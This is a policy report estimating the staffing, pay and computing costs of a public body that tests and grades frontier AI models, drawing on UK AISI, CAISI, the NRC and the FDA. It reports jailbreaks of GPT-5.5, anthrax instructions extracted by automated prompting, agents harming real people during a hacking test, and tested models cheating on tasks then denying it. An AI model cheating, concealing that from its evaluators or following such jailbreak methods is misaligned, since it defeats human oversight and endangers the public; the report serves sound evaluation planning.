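With £66 million and a $7 trillion federal budget, the claim holds only if the British total is about £540 billion, which is close to the combined day-to-day budgets of British departments. Those budgets exclude state pensions, most other welfare payments and debt interest, whereas the American figure includes all of these. The think tank may have compared a partial British total with a full American one, or made some other choice with the same effect.

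With Britain's planned £60 million for 2026/27, the answer falls to about $310 million of federal money. With the likely yearly budget after October's addition, £90 million to £100 million, it rises to between $470 million and $520 million. The claim would be nearly right only if Britain spent the whole extra £120 million in a single year.

Even if calculated correctly, share of government spending would be a poor target, because the United States doesn't have four times as many models to test as Britain. Both countries examine much the same models, and an experiment that takes ten people a month in London takes about ten people a month in Washington. Share of spending does indicate how high a priority something is, so it's a fair way to argue that Britain takes AI evaluation more seriously than the United States does.

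### Where the analogy breaks down

The NRC oversees 95 reactors that stay in place for decades. An inspector can use what they learn about a plant for years, and the operator needs the NRC's approval for many kinds of changes. An AI evaluator's knowledge of a model may be out of date within months. The New York Times reported that UK AISI published its findings on Anthropic's Mythos six days after the company announced it. By comparison, a standard FDA review takes about a year.

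An evaluator that must test models quickly needs more staff than its average yearly workload suggests. Suppose that one test takes 20 people four weeks and that 12 models arrive in a year. The total is 960 person-weeks, or about 20 full-time staff. But if three developers release models in the same month, the evaluator needs 60 people that month. A regulator with hundreds of applications can spread out its work much more easily. Ratios taken from the NRC or the FDA will therefore understate the staff needed by an evaluator with a dozen urgent cases.

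Staffing ratios taken from the FDA will also understate the need for people who run experiments, because UK AISI does much of its testing itself, while the FDA mostly checks trials that companies have run. The New York Times described one session in which four experts used an algorithm to send a chatbot thousands of prompts until it gave instructions for making anthrax. The same team took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot. Even if developers had to supply evidence that met a set standard, a public body would still want to repeat the most important tests.

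The difference in legal powers supports a lower ratio. The NRC and the FDA need people to write rules, inspect sites and act against companies that break them. UK AISI and CAISI do none of this. If an AI body did only the equivalent of the NRC's licensing and research, the comparable NRC staff would be 424 FTE, not 1,380, and the ratio would fall to 7.7 per site. Six developers would then require 46 people, excluding support staff. The ratio for a classifier would fall in between, since it would have to defend its grades but might leave enforcement to another body.

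The power to demand documents can also save work. UK AISI's researchers don't see how developers train their models, so they may spend weeks finding out what a regulator could learn from a document it demanded. ABC News reported that the US administration has not said how it will monitor whether companies keep the commitments they made in September. Giving CAISSI more staff would not settle how that monitoring will be done.

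A ratio that counts a single agency leaves out other organisations that do some of the work. The Institute for Progress expects the departments of Energy and Homeland Security to help build tests for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. Other agencies could buy evaluations from CAISI, so its appropriation might not show its full income. Britain's October package included £165 million for biosecurity, of which £100 million will go to a laboratory that uses AI to detect biological threats. HM Treasury says OpenAI and Anthropic will support that laboratory with up to £200 million in credits for using their models. Some of the laboratory's staff may well advise on the same models that UK AISI tests, but they won't appear in UK AISI's headcount.

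Under the White House plan that Daws described, Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, may let AI companies set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. Nuclear operators have had a similar body since 1979, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which evaluates their plants alongside the NRC. If AI developers set up such a body with 200 inspectors, the public share of all inspectors would fall even if scrutiny increased. Those 200 should count towards total capacity but not towards public staff, because the companies they inspect would pay them.

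## How much work one classification takes

Classifying one frontier model would take roughly 44 to 150 person-weeks of technical work, and a body that graded every frontier model would need about 40 to 190 technical staff. These estimates rest on assumptions about each step, because UK AISI and CAISI publish how many models they test but not how much staff time each test takes.

### How many models the evaluators test

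UK AISI began testing models in November 2023. *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) reports that the institute had tested more than 30 by the end of 2025, which is about 14 a year. At that rate, its 100 technical staff have about seven staff-years for each model, including time spent on research.

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by 5 May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. If the count starts with the centre's first published test, in November 2024, the centre has completed about 27 a year. Its estimated 26 technical staff would then have spent about one staff-year on each. The gap between one staff-year and seven probably reflects differences in counting more than differences in efficiency. One CAISI evaluation may cover a single risk, and experts from other agencies take part.

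The six days between Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview and UK AISI's findings are also a poor guide to the work involved. The institute didn't say when it received the model or how many people tested it. If 20 people had worked all six days, they would have spent 24 five-day person-weeks. That work would have covered only hacking ability, using tests the institute had been developing since 2023.

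The number of frontier models released in 2026 depends on what counts as one. The AI Security Institute's list of publications names seven: Mythos Preview, Mythos 5, GPT-5.5, GPT-6 Astra, Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. Its Mythos study compares Mythos with at least three others from early 2026. That makes at least ten, none of them from Google, Meta or xAI, so the total must be higher. A reasonable range for planning is 12 to 24 models a year, or two to four from each of six developers. The lower end assumes that close variants share a grade.

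### The nine steps

| Step | Who does it | What carries over to the next model | How a thin effort shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Define the harm and the threshold | Weapons scientists, security specialists, lawyers | Almost everything, until the threat changes | Two reviewers give the same evidence different grades |
| Build or refresh the tests | Subject experts, software engineers | Most tests, until models solve them | Every model scores near the top or near zero |
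| Obtain access | Lawyers, security engineers | Contracts and secure connections | Testing starts late, or on a version that refuses to answer |
| Elicit full ability | Machine-learning engineers, subject experts | Tools and prompts, after adjustment | Scores jump when someone else tries harder |
| Test safeguards | People skilled at attacking AI systems | Methods of attack | Outsiders break the safeguards soon after release |
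| Check the developer's security | Penetration testers, insider-threat specialists | Most findings about the same developer | The report describes policies but no attempts to defeat them |
| Judge the evidence and assign a level | Senior scientists who did not run the tests, statisticians | Earlier decisions, as precedents | The reasons repeat scores without linking them to the threshold |
| Hear a challenge | A separate panel, lawyers | The procedure | The people who set the grade also decide the appeal |
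| Reassess after an update | A few people from the original team | Nearly all of the first assessment | The grade describes a version that nobody uses any more |

### Thresholds and tests

The threshold determines which tests are worth building. OpenAI classified Astra as Critical partly because the model could break into many well-protected systems without human guidance. UK AISI tested Mythos on simulated networks with no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so even a perfect score could not have shown whether Mythos met OpenAI's description.

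Developers also need to know the threshold in advance to produce evidence about it. The White House announced on 3 August that it had finalised a voluntary testing framework, but it disclosed neither the document nor the metrics (Wang, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, 2026). It makes sense to keep test questions secret because developers could train their models on them, but that reason doesn't apply to the threshold. In Britain, someone other than UK AISI might have to adopt a threshold, because the institute says it "is not seeking to mandate requirements" (AI Security Institute, *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, 2026).

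DualChem, a chemistry test that Scale AI built with CAISSI, gives some idea of how much work one test takes. It has 600 questions whose answers could be used for good or harm, such as how to carry out a synthesis. Experts selected the questions and reviewers with PhD-level knowledge checked them, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Scale and CAISSI released the test 20 months after announcing their partnership in February 2025, though they probably did not work on it that whole time. If each question took an expert three hours and a reviewer one hour, the questions alone would have taken 2,400 hours, or 60 person-weeks.

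Scale has since run the test on about 30 models, so the effort per model is already small. The models answered about 50% of the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67%. With 600 questions, the margin of error is about four percentage points either way, so that gap is too large to be sampling error. In most cases, models also answered questions they had identified as potentially dangerous. To turn a score of 67% into a risk level, somebody still has to work out how much more a novice could do with that model than with a textbook.

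The Institute for Progress expects such tests to run for many years before they need major updates, so an evaluator could hire engineers to build them and later move those engineers to other work. UK AISI's experience with hacking tests suggests that updates may be needed sooner. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, the institute estimated in November 2025 that models' hacking ability was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and the newest models have exceeded even the faster trend.

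If an evaluator builds a test whose hardest task is four times as long as any that models can manage today, the length they can manage must double twice to reach it. That takes 16 months at the older rate and a little over nine at the newer one. Chemistry questions may well stay useful for longer. But an evaluator that disbanded its test builders after the first year would soon be unable to tell the strongest models apart at hacking.

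### Access and elicitation

A tester needs more than the public version of a model, because a model that refuses to help with an attack may still be able to carry one out. NIST says developers often give CAISI versions with reduced or no safeguards for this reason. CAISI's agreements with developers also allow testing on classified systems. One agreement can cover many models, but CAISI had to renegotiate earlier agreements to fit new instructions from the administration.

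Companies can also withdraw voluntary access. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that neither company would let UK AISI test its new models. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined. The institute published results on GPT-6 Astra three days later, so the refusals evidently did not end all its work on OpenAI's models. But the institute has no legal power to demand a model, as *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) pointed out.

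Most of the testing time then goes to elicitation, which means getting the model to show its full capabilities. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In the first, a model looks for a weakness in one system and retrieves a hidden piece of text. Mythos succeeded in 73% of the expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. In the second, a model must complete a long series of steps across a simulated network. One such test, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos finished it in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

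Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. Mythos was still improving when it reached that limit, so the published result is a minimum. Ten attempts is also a small sample for a decision with financial consequences. Three successes in ten are consistent with a true success rate of about 7% to 65%. With a threshold of 50%, the developer and the classifier could both cite this result in their favor.

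Staff must also read what the model did, because a high score may reflect a shortcut and a low score may reflect a faulty question. UK AISI checked five frontier models for cheating on hacking tasks, and Constantin (2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. The Institute for Progress expects evaluators to go through hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to find such problems. If a model makes 300 attempts and a person spends half an hour on each record, the reading takes nearly four person-weeks. UK AISI has released software to speed this up.

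The tests also need containment. UK AISI paused its highest-risk hacking evaluations in August after AI agents acted against real people during a hacking test. AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that it resumed most of its testing only around 1 October, once several teams had tightened internet access, added live monitoring and reconsidered how they design the tests. A research body can manage a pause of a month or more, but a classifier would have had to delay releases or grade them without its most important hacking tests.

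### Safeguards and security

UK AISI attacked OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for six hours and found a universal jailbreak, a method of prompting that works on many forbidden requests. The jailbreak worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI supplied, including in tasks with many steps, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept the institute from checking the final version (Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*). A classifier would have to check that version, because the grade should describe what the public will use. It would need time for a second round of testing, and perhaps a third.

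Breaking a safeguard can be quick, and one success is enough to prove a weakness. Showing that a safeguard is strong is always slow, because a failed attack proves only that the safeguard withstood that much effort. Whoever does the classification should therefore set the amount of effort in advance, such as 200 hours of expert work, and report it with the result. Attack methods transfer well between models, and UK AISI has automated one way of finding universal jailbreaks.

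Security checks cover whether outsiders could steal the model, an employee could misuse it, or the model could get out of the developer's control. The AI Security Institute already does a little of this by attacking the systems that developers use to monitor their models. One developer's models usually share the same staff, buildings and networks, so a classifier could check each developer once a year and apply the result to all its models.

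### The grade, the challenge and the update

UK AISI concluded that Mythos could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks, but could not say whether it could attack well-defended ones. A research body can properly stop there, but a body that classifies models still has to pick a level. It therefore needs a rule for doubtful cases, such as assigning the higher level until the evidence rules it out. It also needs experienced people who took no part in the tests to review the results, since testers tend to trust their own work.

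The work needed to handle an appeal is the least certain part of the estimate, because neither UK AISI nor CAISI issues grades that a developer could appeal. A developer would probably submit its own new test runs and argue that the classifying body's were faulty. Staff would have to repeat some tests and answer in writing, and a separate panel would hear the dispute.

Updates come quickly, and UK AISI tested a newer version of Mythos about a month after the first findings. The newer version finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that it also finished "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on an industrial control system that no model had completed before, in three of ten. With so few attempts, the rise from three to six on The Last Ones could be luck, but the first success on Cooling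 Tower is better evidence that the model had changed. A classifier could run a short set of tests on every update and repeat the full assessment only if the scores move by a set amount.

### Running tests or reviewing the developer's evidence

A classifier could avoid much of this work by making developers supply the evidence, which they already have. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI ran its full set of pre-release safety evaluations, commissioned attacks on the model's hacking and biology safeguards, and collected feedback from nearly 200 early users.

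Safety cases would organise such evidence for an outside reader. OpenAI's September guidelines call for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards) continues. They cover technical safeguards, working practices and incident investigations. In November, OpenAI introduced safety cases and two reviews, one before a model moves from research to staff use and one before release.

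With review, the classifier doesn't have to build and run every test. Review can also find problems that testing a finished model would miss. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues that severe risks can arise while a company is still using a model internally. Some risks also depend more on the company's procedures than on the model. A test just before release covers neither kind of risk.

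However, reviews take a lot of staff time. The FDA's 7,849 hours on an application for a new active ingredient equal about 196 forty-hour weeks. Apollo Research announced in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that six of its staff would work inside OpenAI for four months, or roughly 100 person-weeks. They will examine essentially one question, whether models try to undermine the measures meant to keep them aligned and under control.

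The larger risk is that the developer chooses what the reviewer sees. Apollo is one of four outside groups in OpenAI's pilot. Another is Transluce, a non-profit laboratory whose staff will spend six weeks from early December on OpenAI's alignment tests, records of earlier runs and safety case documents. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that OpenAI approves these staff, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. But Transluce takes no payment, controls its own report and will disclose which requests OpenAI refused. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full version of the report.

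Other researchers think the access is too narrow. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that such work has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. By 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) had reported that the limits might prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding.

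Legal powers would remove many of these restrictions, but the developer would still have designed the tests and decided how much effort to put into them. The sensible compromise is for the classifier to set the standard of evidence, review all the evidence and repeat a few important tests, without the developer being able to predict which. This takes far less work than running every test and still gives developers a reason to report accurately. The classifier would still need staff who can run the tests, because reviewers who have never tried to elicit a model's capabilities will struggle to recognise a weak attempt.

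### A year's workload

In the low case, the classifier reviews the developer's evidence and repeats the most important tests. In the high case, it runs a full set of tests itself. All figures in the first table are assumptions and are given in person-weeks.

| Work on one model (assumed) | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Apply the threshold and plan the work | 1 | 2 |
| Adapt the tests | 3 | 10 |
| Obtain access and set up | 2 | 6 |
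| Elicit full ability | 12 | 48 |
| Test safeguards | 6 | 20 |
| Judge the evidence and assign a level | 12 | 24 |
| Hear challenges (average) | 2 | 10 |
| Reassess after updates | 6 | 30 |
| Total | 44 | 150 |

In the low case, two people spend two weeks on elicitation for each of three risk areas. In the high case, four people spend three weeks on each of four. Developers challenge a quarter of grades in the low case and half in the high case, and each challenge takes eight and 20 person-weeks respectively. Each model has one update that takes six person-weeks in the low case, and three that take ten each in the high case. Elicitation and safeguard testing make up less than half of the total work in both cases, so even a classifier that ran no tests would still have to do most of the work.

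The yearly calculation also includes security checks at six developers (10 or 40 person-weeks each) and a fixed team that maintains the tests. It assumes that one employee provides 37 working weeks a year, equivalent to the NRC's 1,481 productive hours.

| Yearly workload (assumed) | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Models graded | 12 | 24 |
| Work on models | 528 person-weeks | 3,600 person-weeks |
| Security checks | 60 person-weeks | 240 person-weeks |
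| Staff for this work | 16 | 104 |
| A quarter more, for busy periods | 4 | 26 |
| Fixed team | 20 | 60 |
| Technical staff | 40 | 190 |

The small fixed team has four people for each of three risk areas and eight for software, secure systems and thresholds. The large one has eight for each of four risk areas and 28 for other work, including research on new attacks. The extra quarter for busy periods is modest, so the fixed team would have to help when several releases coincide.

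The low figure of 44 person-weeks per model is close to the one staff-year that CAISSI seems to spend on an evaluation. The high figure of 150 person-weeks is 50% more than Apollo's pilot, which covers far fewer risks. It is still well below UK AISI's seven staff-years, which include research. CAISSI's estimated 26 technical staff would be too few even in the low case. UK AISI's staff of about 100 could handle the low case and continue much of their research, but the high case would need almost twice as many people.

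Staffing depends more on the effort per model than on the number of models. In the high case, halving the number of models from 24 to 12 reduces the staff from 190 to 129. Grading all 24 with the low case's methods and fixed team reduces the staff to 58.

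## What it costs to hire and keep the staff

Technical staff at UK AISI and senior civil servants in Washington can earn a little under $200,000 a year. Anthropic advertises at least $320,000 for similar work in the United States, not counting shares. A team of 100 technical staff would cost an American agency about $36 million a year at government pay and $56 million at developers' salaries. Matching OpenAI's average share awards as well would raise the cost above $200 million.

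### What governments and developers pay

An August 2026 job advertisement from the AI Security Institute, *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, lists five pay levels from £65,000 to £145,000. Each level combines a civil service salary with a "technical allowance". At the top level, an allowance of £70,395 nearly doubles the salary of £74,605. The institute also pays 28.97% of the salary into a pension, but nothing on the allowance.

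The top ordinary federal grade in the United States is GS-15. *Salary Table 2026-DCB* (2026), from the federal personnel office (OPM), lists its maximum salary in Washington as $197,200, up from $195,200 in 2025. Staff reach that maximum at the sixth of ten steps because federal law caps ordinary pay at a rate set for senior political appointees. Without the cap, the top step would pay about $220,000. NIST, CAISI's parent, has its own performance-based pay system, but it probably has the same ceiling, since the bands in the Department of Commerce's *Standard Pay Tables* (2026) also stop at $197,200.

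| Post | Yearly pay, 2026 | In dollars |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, lowest level | £65,000 to £75,000 | $87,000 to $101,000 |
| UK AISI, highest level below senior leaders | £145,000 | $194,000 |
| US civil service, GS-15, Washington | – | $169,279 to $197,200 |
| Anthropic, safeguards red team engineer | – | $320,000 to $405,000 |
| Anthropic, Frontier Red Team research engineer, San Francisco | – | $320,000 to $850,000 |
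| Anthropic, alignment researcher, London | £260,000 to £370,000 | $348,000 to $496,000 |

The Anthropic jobs are similar to a government evaluator's. The engineer in Anthropic's *Red Team Engineer, Safeguards* (2026) attacks the company's own products to find weaknesses, and the one in Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Frontier Red Team (Autonomy)* builds tests of what autonomous systems can do. The London job is the most direct comparison for UK AISI because both employers recruit in the same city. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science, London* offered £250,000 to £270,000 plus shares in January. Built In's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* gave a range of £260,000 to £370,000 in June. The company may have opened the post to more senior people as well as raising pay. The bottom of the June range is 1.8 times the most that UK AISI can offer below its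 leadership.

Shares widen the gap much further. OpenAI's stock-based compensation averages $1.5 million per worker, across a workforce of about 4,000 (Fore, *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*, 2026). A few very large awards can pull that average well above the typical one, and employees of an unlisted company can't freely sell their shares. That may soon change at Anthropic, which filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October. A listing could let its staff sell the shares they have earned (Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic files for IPO*). Some of them could then afford to take a government salary, though others would have a new reason to stay.

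The pay that makes headlines is far higher. In 2025 Meta reportedly offered some researchers packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and in a few cases as much as $1 billion, according to CTech. OpenAI gave some research and engineering staff one-time bonuses of several million dollars. These figures are a poor basis for a public evaluator's budget, because Meta was trying to win senior people from its rivals, and a public body does not need to compete for them to test models.

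### The cost of 100 technical staff

The Institute for Progress estimates the loaded cost of a technical employee at CAISSI by multiplying salary by 1.8:

$195,200 × 1.8 = $351,360, or about $350,000

The multiplier comes from NIST's fiscal 2025 budget, in which internal operations, excluding grants and contracts, cost 1.78 times as much as salaries. At the 2026 ceiling, the loaded cost is about $355,000. This estimate is plausible and perhaps a little low, since it is close to the $341,000 per full-time equivalent that the FDA spends on reviewing new drugs and well below the $499,000 implied by the NRC's hourly rate. It excludes computing and outside contracts. The think tank also applies a single salary to everyone, which overstates the cost of administrators and understates the cost of senior scientists.

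The multiplier overstates overheads at higher salaries, because an engineer on $400,000 doesn't need twice the office space of one on $200,000. The next table therefore shows one version in which overheads stay at $158,000 a person, the amount the multiplier adds to a salary of $197,200, and another in which they rise in proportion to pay. Actual overheads are between the two, since pensions and payroll taxes rise with pay, but are probably closer to the first. The table uses a round $400,000 for industry salary, based on the advertisements above, and the rows with shares add OpenAI's average of $1.5 million.

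| Pay policy | Pay per person | 100 people, fixed overheads | 100 people, overheads at 80% of pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government ceiling | $197,200 | $36 million | $36 million |
| Half of industry salary | $200,000 | $36 million | $36 million |
| Full industry salary | $400,000 | $56 million | $72 million |
| Half of industry salary and shares | $950,000 | $111 million | $171 million |
| Full industry salary and shares | $1.9 million | $206 million | $342 million |

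A government that promises "half of industry pay" is promising nothing new if only salaries count, but almost five times the present pay ceiling if shares are included. Matching industry salaries alone is affordable by the standards of the older regulators. Matching shares as well is not a realistic aim for a public body, and it would mean paying an evaluator almost five times as much as the president.

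In Britain, an employee paid £145,000 costs the employer another £21,600 in pension contributions and £21,000 in payroll tax, which is 15% of pay above £5,000. The total is £187,600 per person, or £18.8 million for 100 people, before offices and equipment. That is 31% of the institute's planned £60 million, though most of its staff earn less than the maximum.

### How the NRC and the FDA pay more

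The FDA has the stronger special hiring power. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 lets it hire scientific and technical staff outside the normal procedures and pay them up to the president's salary of $400,000, about twice the GS-15 ceiling. The agency's average cost per employee shows that few of its staff earn close to that limit. An AI body with the same power could match the salaries developers typically advertise, but not the shares they offer.

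The NRC also has its own pay scale, but this gives ordinary staff little extra. NRC's *General Grade Salary Table 2026-DFW* (2026), which covers the Dallas area, stops at the same $197,200 as the general federal scale. The ADVANCE Act allows the NRC to make direct appointments and pay bonuses for critical posts, but the agency had not used these powers as of April 2026.

Neither agency's record shows that higher pay keeps staff. Staffing in the FDA's human drugs programme rose by 16% between fiscal 2023 and 2025, but fee income was growing too, and the government then cut posts for reasons unrelated to pay. At the NRC, departures in the first nine months of fiscal 2026 came to about 15% of the staff it expected to use that year, but this doesn't show that the hiring powers failed, because the agency had not used them. The limited lesson for an AI body is that a legal power to pay more is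 little use if its leaders have been ordered to shrink it.

### Ways to hire

CAISI could already pay some people more than the GS-15 ceiling. The Institute for Progress recommends hiring senior researchers and team leaders through NIST's senior scientist posts or through "excepted service" appointments, which bypass ordinary hiring rules. The senior scientist posts pay at most about $228,000, only 16% above the GS-15 ceiling. According to *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, by the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, federal pay tops out at around $250,000, a fraction of what the median AI specialist earns in industry. The think tank wants Congress to create a hiring power for "Highly Qualified AI Experts" and a part-time reserve of technologists who would keep their private jobs. The reserve would be better suited to building tests than to grading, since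 some members could work for the companies under review.

CAISI normally hires staff on fixed terms. NIST advertised a position for a member of technical staff with an appointment of up to four years. It used direct-hire authority, a faster procedure for occupations with a severe shortage of candidates. But according to the vacancy notice, the new hire may have to serve a one-year trial, after which the job ends unless the agency certifies in writing that keeping the person "advances the public interest". Someone leaving a secure job at a developer would have to accept that risk as well as a pay cut.

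Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, American agencies can borrow staff from universities, state governments and some non-profits, and the borrowed staff can keep their existing salaries. The act doesn't cover employees of for-profit companies, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest but also excludes most people who have worked on frontier models. The Institute for Progress describes these assignments and loans of staff from other agencies as piecemeal, and thinks they would not be enough even for a limited version of the centre.

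A fellowship can pay a young researcher for a year or two and may lead to a permanent post. CAISSI's Applied Systems team takes part in a research associateship programme run through the National Academies, which has two application rounds a year. The proposed EPIC Act would create a foundation through which companies and philanthropies could pay for larger fellowship schemes at NIST. This would work well for general research, but it would be a mistake for a classifier to let a developer pay the people who grade its models, even through a foundation.

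The pay scales don't apply to contractors. An employee who costs $355,000 a year and works 1,481 productive hours (the NRC's assumption) costs $240 an hour, so a contractor who needs no office or equipment is cheaper at any rate below that. Specialists in breaking into computer networks often charge more, but they are still good value for a three-week job that comes up twice a year. The drawbacks are that contractors take what they learn with them when they leave, and that the best ones may also work for developers.

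The pool of candidates is small under any type of contract. NIST's *Careers at CAISI* limits jobs to US citizens who can work in person in Washington or San Francisco. UK AISI can hire some foreign nationals, and the head of its red team, Xander Davies, is American. But the August post needed a security clearance that normally requires five years' residence in Britain.

### Who stays

Neither UK AISI nor CAISI appears to publish a turnover rate. UK AISI has grown, so it has hired people faster than it has lost them. The New York Times reported that many of its staff had turned down multimillion-dollar packages from AI companies, and that some described their work as a government "tour of duty". A tour of duty is temporary, so a budget should allow for many of these staff leaving after two or three years.

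CAISI's difficulties have had more to do with politics than with pay. In February 2025 NIST planned to dismiss staff who were still on probation, 497 of them according to Lawfare. Most of the centre's staff were on probation because the centre was so new, Fortune (2025) reported. The centre survived, and in July 2026 Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* still credited it with some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work on OpenAI's models. In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials, a tenth of its staff of about 30, to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

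At the end of September all six of the centre's teams were listed as "not hiring at this time". Money may well be the reason. A budget of $10 million pays for 28 people at $355,000 each. If the centre matched developers' salaries without a larger appropriation, it could afford only 18.

Higher pay can partly cover its own cost if it makes people stay longer. Suppose a body has 100 technical staff who stay for two years on average, so 50 leave each year, and each replacement loses six months to vetting and learning the job. The body loses 25 staff-years annually. If people stayed for four years, it would lose 12.5. At a loaded cost of $355,000 per staff-year, the difference is worth about $4.4 million, enough to give everyone a rise of about $44,000. It is unclear whether a rise of that size would double the average stay. It probably wouldn't for most people who could earn $400,000 plus shares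 elsewhere, but it might for someone with a family who is deciding whether to leave now or in a year.

### Shares, past employers and future ones

A government body that evaluates AI needs people who have worked at developers, because they know how companies train models and where the weak points are. Many own shares in the company they left. An evaluator with $2 million in shares gains or loses $20,000 when the price moves by 1%, which is more than a month's pay at the federal ceiling. A grade that delays a major release could move the price by much more than 1%.

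Ian Hogarth, who chairs UK AISI, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after he joined, to avoid a conflict of interest. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and by May 2026 The New York Times expected it to be worth $900 billion soon. At 225 times its early 2023 value, a £10,000 stake could have grown to £2.25 million, before dilution by new investors. Hogarth told the newspaper that selling was "expensive" but right. Few employers ask for such a sacrifice, and a body that requires it will lose some good candidates.

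American law bars federal employees from working on matters that affect their own finances. NIST requires CAISI's technical staff to file a confidential financial disclosure within 30 days of starting and every year after that. The federal ethics office can let people who must sell assets defer the tax on their gains. But shares in an unlisted company can be hard to sell, and the America First Policy Institute counts the rules on selling assets among the things that make government uncompetitive as an employer. An evaluation body could instead keep a new employee away from the former employer's models until the shares are sold. This is manageable for a large team that tests models from six developers, but not for a body whose only two biology specialists both came from Anthropic, because neither could test Anthropic's models.

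Past employment can also create political trouble. Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, lost the directorship of the American centre within days in April. Transformer attributed his removal partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic, but Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, cited a Commerce Department official who said only that the department had decided to go in another direction. After seeing this, a researcher at a developer would have reason to hesitate before applying.

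Conflicts of interest over future jobs are harder to control than those over investments, which an evaluator can sell. An evaluator who hopes to join a developer next year might give the company the benefit of the doubt, or arrive there knowing which tests the government keeps secret. American law forbids former officials to represent a company before the government on a specific case they handled, but it doesn't stop them from taking a job there. A paid waiting period would help, as would changing the secret tests when key people leave. If 20 of 100 staff left each year and each received six months' salary before joining a developer, the waiting period would cost about $2 million a year, or 6% of the team's loaded cost.

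### How far mission and access go

In its advertisement, UK AISI tries to persuade candidates to accept lower pay. It offers access to several frontier models before release, plenty of computing, contact with the Prime Minister's office, and freedom to pursue research "without product pressure". Staff can publish, and the institute promises good staff important problems early. Davies was running the red team at 25, after choosing the institute over a technology job in San Francisco. Developers can offer access and computing only for their own models, and they can't offer independence.

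Recruiting people through their concern about AI risk evidently works, because the institute has assembled a strong team at a fraction of industry pay. But reporters can interview only the people who accepted the offer, so a newspaper profile leaves out those who saw the salary and never applied. Skilled people with this motive may also be scarce. Attracting 100 who care enough about AI risk to give up most of their income does not prove that another 100 exist.

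Some of what attracts staff is also outside the employer's control. When developers withhold a model, as OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly did in Britain in September, they weaken the institute's main attraction for staff. CAISSI can no longer promise researchers that their reports will be published. Transformer suggests that writing the centre into law would make it stable enough to attract more talent, and that would cost much less than a pay rise.

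External classification would make the job less appealing. Staff who now choose research questions would spend more of their time on deadlines, written reasons and disputes with company lawyers. Someone drawn by the mission to spend two years discovering how models cheat may not want to spend four years grading updates. The classifying body could let people alternate between casework and research, and reserve its highest salaries for posts it can't otherwise fill. Raising the salaries of 20 of 100 staff from the federal ceiling to $400,000 would cost about $4.1 million a year, compared with about $20 million for all 100.

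## What it costs to run the tests

At developers' current list prices, one run of a large hacking test costs roughly $13,000 to $30,000, and a test of short questions costs about $500. One American evaluator costs about $30,000 a month. A classifier would run such tests many times a year, so its yearly computing bill could be $1.4 million to $14 million. That bill would roughly double if the hardest tasks got ten times as much computing.

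### Why cheap tests understate ability

In a short question test, a model gives one answer. In an agent test, it runs commands and uses each result to choose the next step, sometimes for hours. Every step uses tokens, and developers charge for each token. Evaluators also repeat each task, because a model that fails once may succeed on the next attempt. To control the cost, they usually limit the number of tokens per attempt.

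UK AISI has found that token limits can hide what models are able to do. In March 2026, it and Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking skills, let models use up to 50 million tokens per attempt. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million.

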